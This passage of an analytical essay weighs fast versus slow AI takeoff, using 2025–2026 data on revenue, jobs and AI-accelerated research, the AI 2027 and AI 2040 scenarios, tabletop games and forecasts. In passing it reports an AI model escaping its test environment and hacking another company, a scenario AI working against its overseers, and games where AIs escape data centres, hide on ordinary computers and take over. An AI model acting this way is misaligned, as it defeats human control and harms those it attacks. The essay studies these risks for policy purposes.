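Whether a state would carry out the threat depends partly on its confidence in its own nuclear second strike. A state that trusts its second strike can tolerate falling behind in AI and has little reason to risk a war, but one that expects to lose it has a very strong reason to act. Serious sabotage is therefore less likely if Winter-Levy and Lalwani's conclusion is right, and more likely if Pimpale's is.

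A threat of major sabotage is more credible in the unchanged world, where a rival expects a sudden and decisive lead, than in the transformed one. Mazarr similarly argues that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) suits a sudden transition, but that the real one will be gradual and uneven. In a transformed world without a decisive lead, no single AI advance would justify a war, and sabotage might hit a data centre that hospitals and banks in many countries use. Spying and minor cyberattacks would still be credible there because they carry little risk.

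In the unchanged world, a rival has the strongest motive to attack but the least time and evidence, so its leaders might never act. The threat of attack would probably be most credible in a mixed case, where years of powerful AI had convinced governments of the danger and one country then began automated research in a few large data centres. Rivals would have plans ready and know where to look. They would also be most likely to mistake an ordinary large data centre for one of these and attack it.

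## What measurements of AI in 2025 and 2026 show

Whether AGI will arrive in an unchanged world, a transformed one or a mixture of the two is partly an empirical question. Companies and independent researchers have published much more relevant data since 2025, most of it about released products and whole economies. Evidence about research inside the leading companies is scarcer but matters more for judging how fast takeoff will be.

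### Output, jobs and revenue

World output is growing far too slowly to double in four years, as Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires. The four years from January 2025 could still qualify, but if output grew at its usual 2.8% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by almost 38% in both 2027 and 2028.

The labour market shows no sign of such a boom. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. AI seems to be affecting early-career hiring well before total employment.

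Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. The layoff count could be too high, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because others may prefer not to mention AI. Even several times as many layoffs would be few in a country with about 160 million workers. More than a billion people already use AI, so a lack of users doesn't explain the small effect.

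AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the rest of the economy. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), and its revenue in the latest quarter was about 12 times that of a year earlier. Benjamin Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026.

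Part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because it had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold. Anthropic has since slowed. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, which would be between four- and fivefold growth if that pace held for a year.

These sums are still tiny compared with the world economy. Anthropic's revenue so far in 2026 is equivalent to about $44 billion a year, less than 0.05% of world output. If it grew tenfold in a year and every dollar were new output, it would add about 0.4% to the world's total. A second tenfold year would add 4%, and a third 40%. Three such years can't be counted on, but the possibility makes low growth in 2026 weak evidence about growth in 2029.

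The revenue fits Christiano's series of smaller prizes better than the profits do, and investors are paying mostly for what they expect AI to do later. Anthropic's operating margin in its latest quarter was −3%. According to Observer, the company has committed $900.9 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with much of the spending extending to 2045. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

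In a 2025 forum discussion, one participant argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense had not begun, because AI had had no discernible effect on world output. Another replied that it had begun, but under conditions nobody had modelled, with AI that was better than most people at some things but still wasn't AGI. The first answered that if takeoff had started, or if AGI was only a few years away, Christiano would call the takeoff fast, because AI had clearly not transformed the world yet.

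That conclusion about output still holds in late 2026, but the conditional part of the argument matters more because there is now better evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Most of this evidence comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its researchers examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure might be as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

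The clearest public figure is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

The result depends on models that the public can't use. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and otherwise the old rate of progress. Anthropic's earlier figures are consistent with this. Its trend line rose by 13.6 points a year, and Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months ahead of the trend. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only one point above it. Adding the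 unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible.

Infobae lists several of METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the work and wasn't confident. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

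If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all the extra progress. If compute and algorithms each used to provide half of the progress, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. If algorithms used to provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

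Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to double or triple the pace of progress. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, and faster progress uses up the easier ones sooner, so the speed-up must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess for late 2026 is that researchers will need to work about ten times as fast.

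Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls. Users of its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, though, because people answered with little effort and a person can speed up without the company speeding up as much. Cotra's figure also depends heavily on the model used to calculate it. If computing power matters twice as much as labour, researchers would have to work 8 to 27 times as fast, even before accounting for the extra difficulty. Most of that range is hard to believe, which would be a reason to doubt that AI caused the whole doubling.

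Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research plausibly explains the difference. Cotra thought METR's findings already met it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that both statements can be true, since the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. The filing is therefore partly a forecast, although it comes from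 people with unusually good data and legal reasons not to mislead investors.

OpenAI has sped up too, but explains it differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training for particular tasks. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and recently below 0.8. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation.

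Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss is an excellent research tool, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but it misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise things like writing code and solving science problems. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, reproduces some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's index:

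| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, that gain would take more than a year and a half. So OpenAI's flat loss curve before 2026 doesn't mean its models had stopped improving.

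Kaplan also writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. This supports METR's finding that extra training compute did not cause the acceleration. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cautions that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if researchers find better algorithms by running experiments.

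The strongest dissent concerns the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's internal systems could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's benchmark trend implied. He thinks this is because benchmarks need tasks a machine can mark, and real work is messier. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration since reasoning models appeared in 2024, but similarly warned that it may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's own staff say in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

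Naam's evidence is a good reason not to extrapolate the doubling to all work. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the doubling, because AI research includes plenty of code and experiments that a machine can check. The evidence may also help explain why fast progress on benchmarks has had so little effect on output.

### How far ahead the leaders are

Public rankings suggest that no developer keeps a lead for long. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in early 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. This figure measures how long the public waits for a better model from any developer, not how far the first company is ahead of the second.

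Companies also hold models back. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had kept Mythos from general release between February and June and had probably given up much of a "several-month model lead". METR's assessment covered three newer Anthropic models that finished training between July and October, so the first was at least three months old, and still unreleased, when METR finished its work. OpenAI's next internal model has a lower loss than its released GPT-6.2, according to thezvi. A delay of three or four months between finishing a model and releasing it is longer than most models stay at the top of the rankings, so one company could be well ahead without the rankings showing it.

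Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a better idea of how quickly capability spreads. The table combines the estimates in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* with a British government institute's estimate, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Published | What the comparison covers | Lag behind the best closed models |
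|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Overall capability | about 3 months |
| May 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cyber capabilities (British institute) | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

The later rows cover narrower abilities, so they don't prove that the overall gap has widened. But the gap in capability can grow while the gap in months stays constant, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the ramp. Epoch AI found that the four-month lag in early 2026 equaled 8 points on its index. If the frontier starts to advance twice as fast, a follower that stays four months behind will be 16 points behind.

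ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind the United States and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers could not draw on American work. According to the article, Chinese developers train on the output of American models, use efficiency gains that American companies have already proved, read published research and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. If the estimate is right, this diffusion removes about half of the lead that the United States would otherwise have. A leader that releases models later therefore gives followers less to copy.

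Beliefs about the gap don't closely match the measurements. Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington still often describe China as catching up or about to win. Nobody Qian asked there could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. In several of the racing models, this kind of uncertainty leads to trouble.

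The American lead meets the 0.3-year minimum in Kokotajlo's range for a sufficient lead, but that minimum assumes that technology in general is advancing 100 times as fast as in the industrial era. In late 2026, only AI research shows a measured speed-up, of about twofold.

How secure the lead is depends on what it consists of. If the best models need fewer than 10^26 operations, a rival that learns the right algorithms may not need an enormous data centre to use them. backslashN worries that this would undermine agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. It would also make AI less like the atomic bomb, whose main bottleneck was uranium. This difference is limited, though, because inventing the next algorithm takes many more experiments than copying the last one.

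### Fields that AI has already changed

Software is the clearest case. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and equal quality is a large assumption. Kwa's figure is still a separate estimate of the speed-up, and a more cautious one than Cotra's, which is about tenfold.

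In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 mathematics problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. According to The Free Press Journal, after OpenAI upgraded one of the models, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand at what loss such abilities would appear. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that a small improvement in a system can suddenly change what it achieves. However, the change was confined to one field, and people had time to notice it.

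In December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. The agencies and eight large companies, including Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. The full situation was still unclear when thezvi described it in *AI #197* and warned readers to expect AI to break things nobody had thought to list.

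AI has shortened the time that defenders of computer systems have to distribute a fix. In a test that Epoch AI published on October 29, 2026, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders could once assume that few people had the skill to do this within a few days. Now they have to publish and distribute fixes at almost the same time, and a lead held by well-behaved companies doesn't help them much if a downloadable model is good enough to build such attacks.

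In all four fields, a machine can often check the result quickly by running a program, verifying a proof or trying an attack. Most paid work cannot be checked this way. If quick checking is why these fields changed first, the rest of the economy may follow slowly even while AI research, which is partly coding, keeps accelerating.

### Which account the present resembles

The data fit a mixture of the two accounts better than either one alone, but both allow for a period like this one. Planned Obsolescence notes that even on the fast view, AI's abilities can grow smoothly before people outside AI companies feel much of a takeoff.

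Whether AGI arrives in an unchanged or a transformed world depends on whether growth and physical automation accelerate before AI can do research by itself. At Anthropic, AI still worked mainly as an assistant in October 2026, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. If full automation came in 2027 or 2028, the economy would probably look much as it does now, with more data centres. If it took another decade, AI would have transformed a great deal by then, even if revenue grew only half as fast as in 2026.

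Even if AGI arrived early, the world would differ from the unchanged one that Christiano said in 2018 others were imagining. Shlegeris had expected that, in a fast takeoff, the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022. Since then, governments have seen AI solve famous problems and speed up attacks on ordinary software, and a leading developer has told investors that it expects AI to double the pace of progress. Governments now have much more than arguments to judge by, even though economic output has barely changed.

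The leads don't match the classic picture either. The gap is about half a year between countries and perhaps less between companies, which is too short to be decisive at the present pace of technology. Late 2026 is closest to the combination that strategists discuss least, in which AI has changed the economy only modestly and nobody is decisively ahead. Someone could gain a decisive lead before the economy changes much more, because faster research would make an existing lead more valuable long before new factories raised output.

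## What scenario exercises and expert forecasts add

Measurements of present AI can't show what governments and companies would do if AI research became fully automated next year, so people have written detailed scenarios, run role-playing games and surveyed forecasters. Because all three methods depend on judgement, they are better at showing how events could fit together than how likely those events are.

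### A short lead in a barely changed world

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), which draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote it one period at a time, choosing what seemed most likely to happen next. A fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By March 2027 the company has AI that codes better than any person, and if it keeps racing, it has superintelligence by December.

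The story's outcome depends on a decision in October 2027. OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The rest of society has had little time to change, because OpenBrain released a cheap AI better than its typical employee only three months earlier. Companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers, the stock market is booming, and a fifth of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. But world output has not doubled over four years, so the story does not meet Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

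In mid-2026, China's leading company is about six months behind. It later steals a copy of one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 it is only two months behind. Its deficit in research has nevertheless grown. AI makes OpenBrain's algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as normal in early 2026, 10 times as fast in June 2027 and 25 times as fast in August. A six-month lead at 1.5 times the normal pace is worth nine months of ordinary progress. A two-month lead at an average of about 17 times is worth almost three years. The lead has shrunk by two thirds in calendar time while roughly quadrupling in accumulated research, much like the distance between Kokotajlo's two cars. (It is not a three-year lead in weapons, because these figures cover only algorithms.)

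Nobody in the AI 2027 scenario knows whether a two-month lead is enough to be decisive. OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to pause because they fear that China would take the lead and, with it, control of the future. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that superintelligence would be a decisive strategic advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons. He thinks that if the United States were three months from getting it first, China might attack American data centres or seek a deal. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years without achieving domination, which weakens the comparison.

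A detailed story is also less likely to come true than a vague one. A story with 20 independent steps, each 90% likely, has only a 12% chance of coming true. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, makes this point in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) and says the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

AI 2027 estimates that the progress it describes for 2027, from AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AI that beats everyone at everything, could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. It could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. This range covers both accounts of how AGI arrives, because five years would be long enough for much of the economy to change first.

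### How the scenario has held up

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm date. In November 2025 the writers added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but their medians were somewhat later. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was then 2028, while the other writers' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier during 2026. By July 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028.

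Some of the scenario's numbers look accurate so far. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026. Anthropic actually took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year. The scenario also has AI tripling the pace of algorithmic progress in January 2027. Cotra's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 was two to three times the old pace.

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo said events were going roughly as he had expected, though alignment looked a bit worse and governance looked better. Alignment looked worse because an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, which is worse than anything that happens in *AI 2027*'s version of 2026. Governance looked better because the Trump administration had been more willing to restrain AI companies than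 he had expected.

This is a respectable record, but it covers the easier part of the forecast. The writers based their predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on existing trends and said their guesses became much less reliable after that. Good predictions of revenue and coding tools are only weak evidence that AI will go from superhuman coding to superintelligence in nine months.

### An agreement reached before the boom

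Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The group describes it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China agree on "Plan A" and delay it until 2040.

The agreement comes in 2029, by which time politics has changed far more than the economy. According to Hamamoto, AI dominates the 2028 election in the scenario, and data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget. The boom comes later, with annual growth reaching about 50% in 2032, when AI and robots still do only about 20% of work by value. Politicians have to act on what AI seems about to do, with some evidence from what it has already done.

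In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander fears that without a deal, "a basically normal world" could come under the control of superintelligence within a year or two.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China. In a passage of the scenario that hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*, the United States has "a significant lead" in 2029 and more computing power to extend it. In another quoted passage, the default time from AI that matches top human experts to superintelligence is two months. If the lead were still six months, the United States would have superintelligence four months before China had expert-level AI.

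Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing everyone down. The two countries declare their chips, inspect each other's data centres and temporarily stop training new models. When training resumes, developers publish nearly all their research, so companies in many countries can catch up. Kokotajlo argues that, without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would not let anyone take over the world. He thinks whether a lead is decisive depends mainly on how fast AI is improving, which governments can control.

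The size of the lead also affects who wants a deal. Alexander thinks China would accept because it is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. In a reply to the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, Kokotajlo conceded that this argument would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to agree. The scenario resolves the leading country's reluctance by assuming that the American government makes wise choices. That is fair in a recommendation, but it can't show that a country would give up a lead it believed to be decisive.

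The critique's main objection is that the plan covers monitoring at length but includes little on how governments would settle disputes over what the monitors find. Each country would also be able to cripple the other's economy. The plan calls for destroying the data centres built under the deal if the deal collapses, and places China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia to make this easier.

The measure is so drastic because computing power can accumulate during a slowdown. Kokotajlo's rough guess is that ten times as much computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken a year at the start of the agreement might take only five weeks after the agreement breaks down. A transformed world could therefore have the fastest takeoff if people had spent years building data centres and then stopped cooperating.

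Lifland has estimated how Plan A would compare with the alternatives if the United States adopted one of them in early 2029. The table shows his figures, as reported by Hamamoto, and the range of probabilities that five of the scenario's authors assigned to each option. Takeoff here means the period from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over.

| Course | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
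|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | about 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotage of China's AI programme | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| American regulation without a deal | about 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than sabotage, spending the lead or racing. In the last two rows, spending part of the lead lengthens takeoff by only about a month but raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points. On these estimates, what a leader does with a short delay matters a great deal, and even a lead of a few months is worth using for safety.

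Kokotajlo and his coauthors have already changed their minds about part of the story. He told both Lawfare and 80,000 Hours that he wished the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. He now considers that order more plausible, and thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burden.

Both scenarios come from largely the same group and assume that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence unless somebody stops it. Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* varies more assumptions. Its five scenarios differ in whether progress is fast or gradual and, separately, in whether one actor dominates development or several compete. In the gradual scenarios, though, progress levels off and AI becomes a set of narrower tools, which leaves out a world where AI transforms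 the economy for years before becoming AGI.

### What happens when people play it out

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the characters that a single author would control in a written scenario, so they can surprise each other. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 of these exercises. Most start a few months before AI research is automated, in the world of *AI 2027* or a version of it that takes place up to three years later. Players represent governments, companies and the AIs, and do what they think their character would do. A game has six or seven turns and covers about a year.

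Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that players in these exercises usually race. The United States competes with China, American companies compete with each other, and the president fights the companies for control. Other countries realize late what is happening, and the public is angry but accomplishes little. By the end there is usually superintelligence, and people have put it in charge of so much that it could easily take over if it wanted to. In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the players running the companies told them to go faster.

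Players most often change their behaviour after a specific incident, such as an AI escaping from a data centre. Leaders who had been racing suddenly want to shut everything down, and they then cooperate, though usually too late. In about four games, an AI's escape led to an international agreement that closed most of the world's data centres. Those games ended with a small secret project still running on smuggled chips and the escaped AI hiding on ordinary computers.

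About ten other games started with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In roughly two of them, governments limited computing power without requiring transparency, and safety research made little progress. A new administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

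These games are useful for finding problems that a plan's supporters have missed, but they are poor evidence of how often real governments would race. The organisers choose the starting point, so the games don't test whether the world would have changed much before research was automated. The person playing the AIs decides whether they are aligned, which largely determines the ending. Some of the games were part of the research for *AI 2027*, so their resemblance to that scenario isn't independent evidence for it.

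*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) collects what three senior facilitators learned from running Intelligence Rising, an older game that dates from 2018. They have seen many players make similar choices, but their existing beliefs can easily influence what they remember. The game is also meant to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and a game that raises awareness well will tend to include a catastrophe that players can cause.

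RAND's crisis exercises show more specifically what changes behaviour, as belief in a lasting advantage made participants more aggressive. In all these exercises, however, the players risk nothing, so they might be less careful with an imaginary country than with a real one. People who volunteer to play out an AI crisis also probably already find one plausible.

### What forecasters expect

Surveys reach more people than tabletop exercises, and many respondents expect much slower change than the scenario writers do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025), the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies predicted. The experts also disagreed widely, and their disagreement accounted for about half of the total variation in their forecasts. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half.

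One of their forecasts has already come true. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Only the timing is surprising, since a 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years gives the first year only about 4%. This suggests that the experts were too cautious about mathematics, but it is much weaker evidence about the economy, where AI's effects have remained small.

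The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed another group in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would outperform even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record in past forecasting contests, said 2047. The median superforecaster gave the milestone an 80% chance.

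The time between an early AI milestone and a late one is a better guide than the date of AGI to what the world will be like when AGI arrives. AGI in 2047 could follow 20 years of rapid growth, or 20 years of disappointment and then one sudden breakthrough. The same survey asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, so both groups expected about 20 years between AI that can do a day's programming and AI that can do nearly all office work better than good professionals. In *AI 2027*, getting from superhuman coding to superintelligence takes nine months.

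Part of that difference comes from using different milestones, since completing an eight-hour task is much easier than replacing the best programmers. The gap between two median dates may also differ from the gap a typical forecaster expects. Still, weaker AI would have plenty of time to transform the world in 20 years and almost none in nine months. Even a long gap would not rule out a decisive lead. In Sytsma's simulations, a country that pulled ahead without an intelligence explosion took a median of 14.5 years to become 100 times as rich as its rival.

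## What companies and governments have done

Governments and companies have to act before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Their actions are often better evidence of what they expect than their statements, because a policy that makes sense if a short lead is decisive may make little sense if it isn't.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027 and that automated research could then produce a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and might even be enough to disarm a nuclear power. He wanted American AI companies to guard their secrets much better and build their data centres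 at home, and he expected the government to take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028.

Almost all of this, including the argument about safety, depends on a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead can spend some months of its lead on alignment, while a country two months ahead will feel that it can't. This is a fair point about leads in general. The Gulf War comparison is weaker, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The American lead over China in late 2026 is also only about half a year, below the bottom of his range.

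In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US race to AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. It wanted Congress to fund long-term contracts for leading AI and data-centre companies. The commission assumed that reaching AGI first was worth a national effort, but did little to show that being first would be decisive. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had hardly any evidence of a similar Chinese programme.

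Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to this kind of proposal in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn that a race for a DSA could provoke an attack or end in loss of control. They add that a government that keeps control may escape every check on its power at home. The prospect of a DSA is therefore both the reason to race and the source of these dangers. The only good answer I find in the case for racing is that a rival may already be racing, which is the claim with the least evidence.

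In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the Trump administration expects the country with the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards and collect the economic and military benefits. It therefore encourages models that anyone can download, and wants American companies to sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software. A government that expected a few months' lead to decide everything would be unlikely to help other countries catch up in this way. The plan makes much more sense in a transformed world, where countries compete for market share over many years.

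Trump himself has sounded more like Aschenbrenner. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," he said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place. Many developers talk the same way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects such statements and argues that their accuracy is somewhat beside the point, because if the people running the companies believe that the winner decides humanity's future, they will compete accordingly.

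### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to keep China behind, which could be useful whether or not a lead is decisive. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

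The same article reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. He told reporters it would be unwise to insult China just before visiting, and suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips there in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was frustrated that the Commerce Department was taking so long to restrict certain other chips.

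A government that thought chips would decide who rules the world would probably not time its controls around a summit. Trump's remark about Blackwell fits a policy of staying a fixed distance ahead, which makes sense if the advantage is commercial or if a steady lead is enough. Or the policy may have no single aim, since the officials in charge of it disagree.

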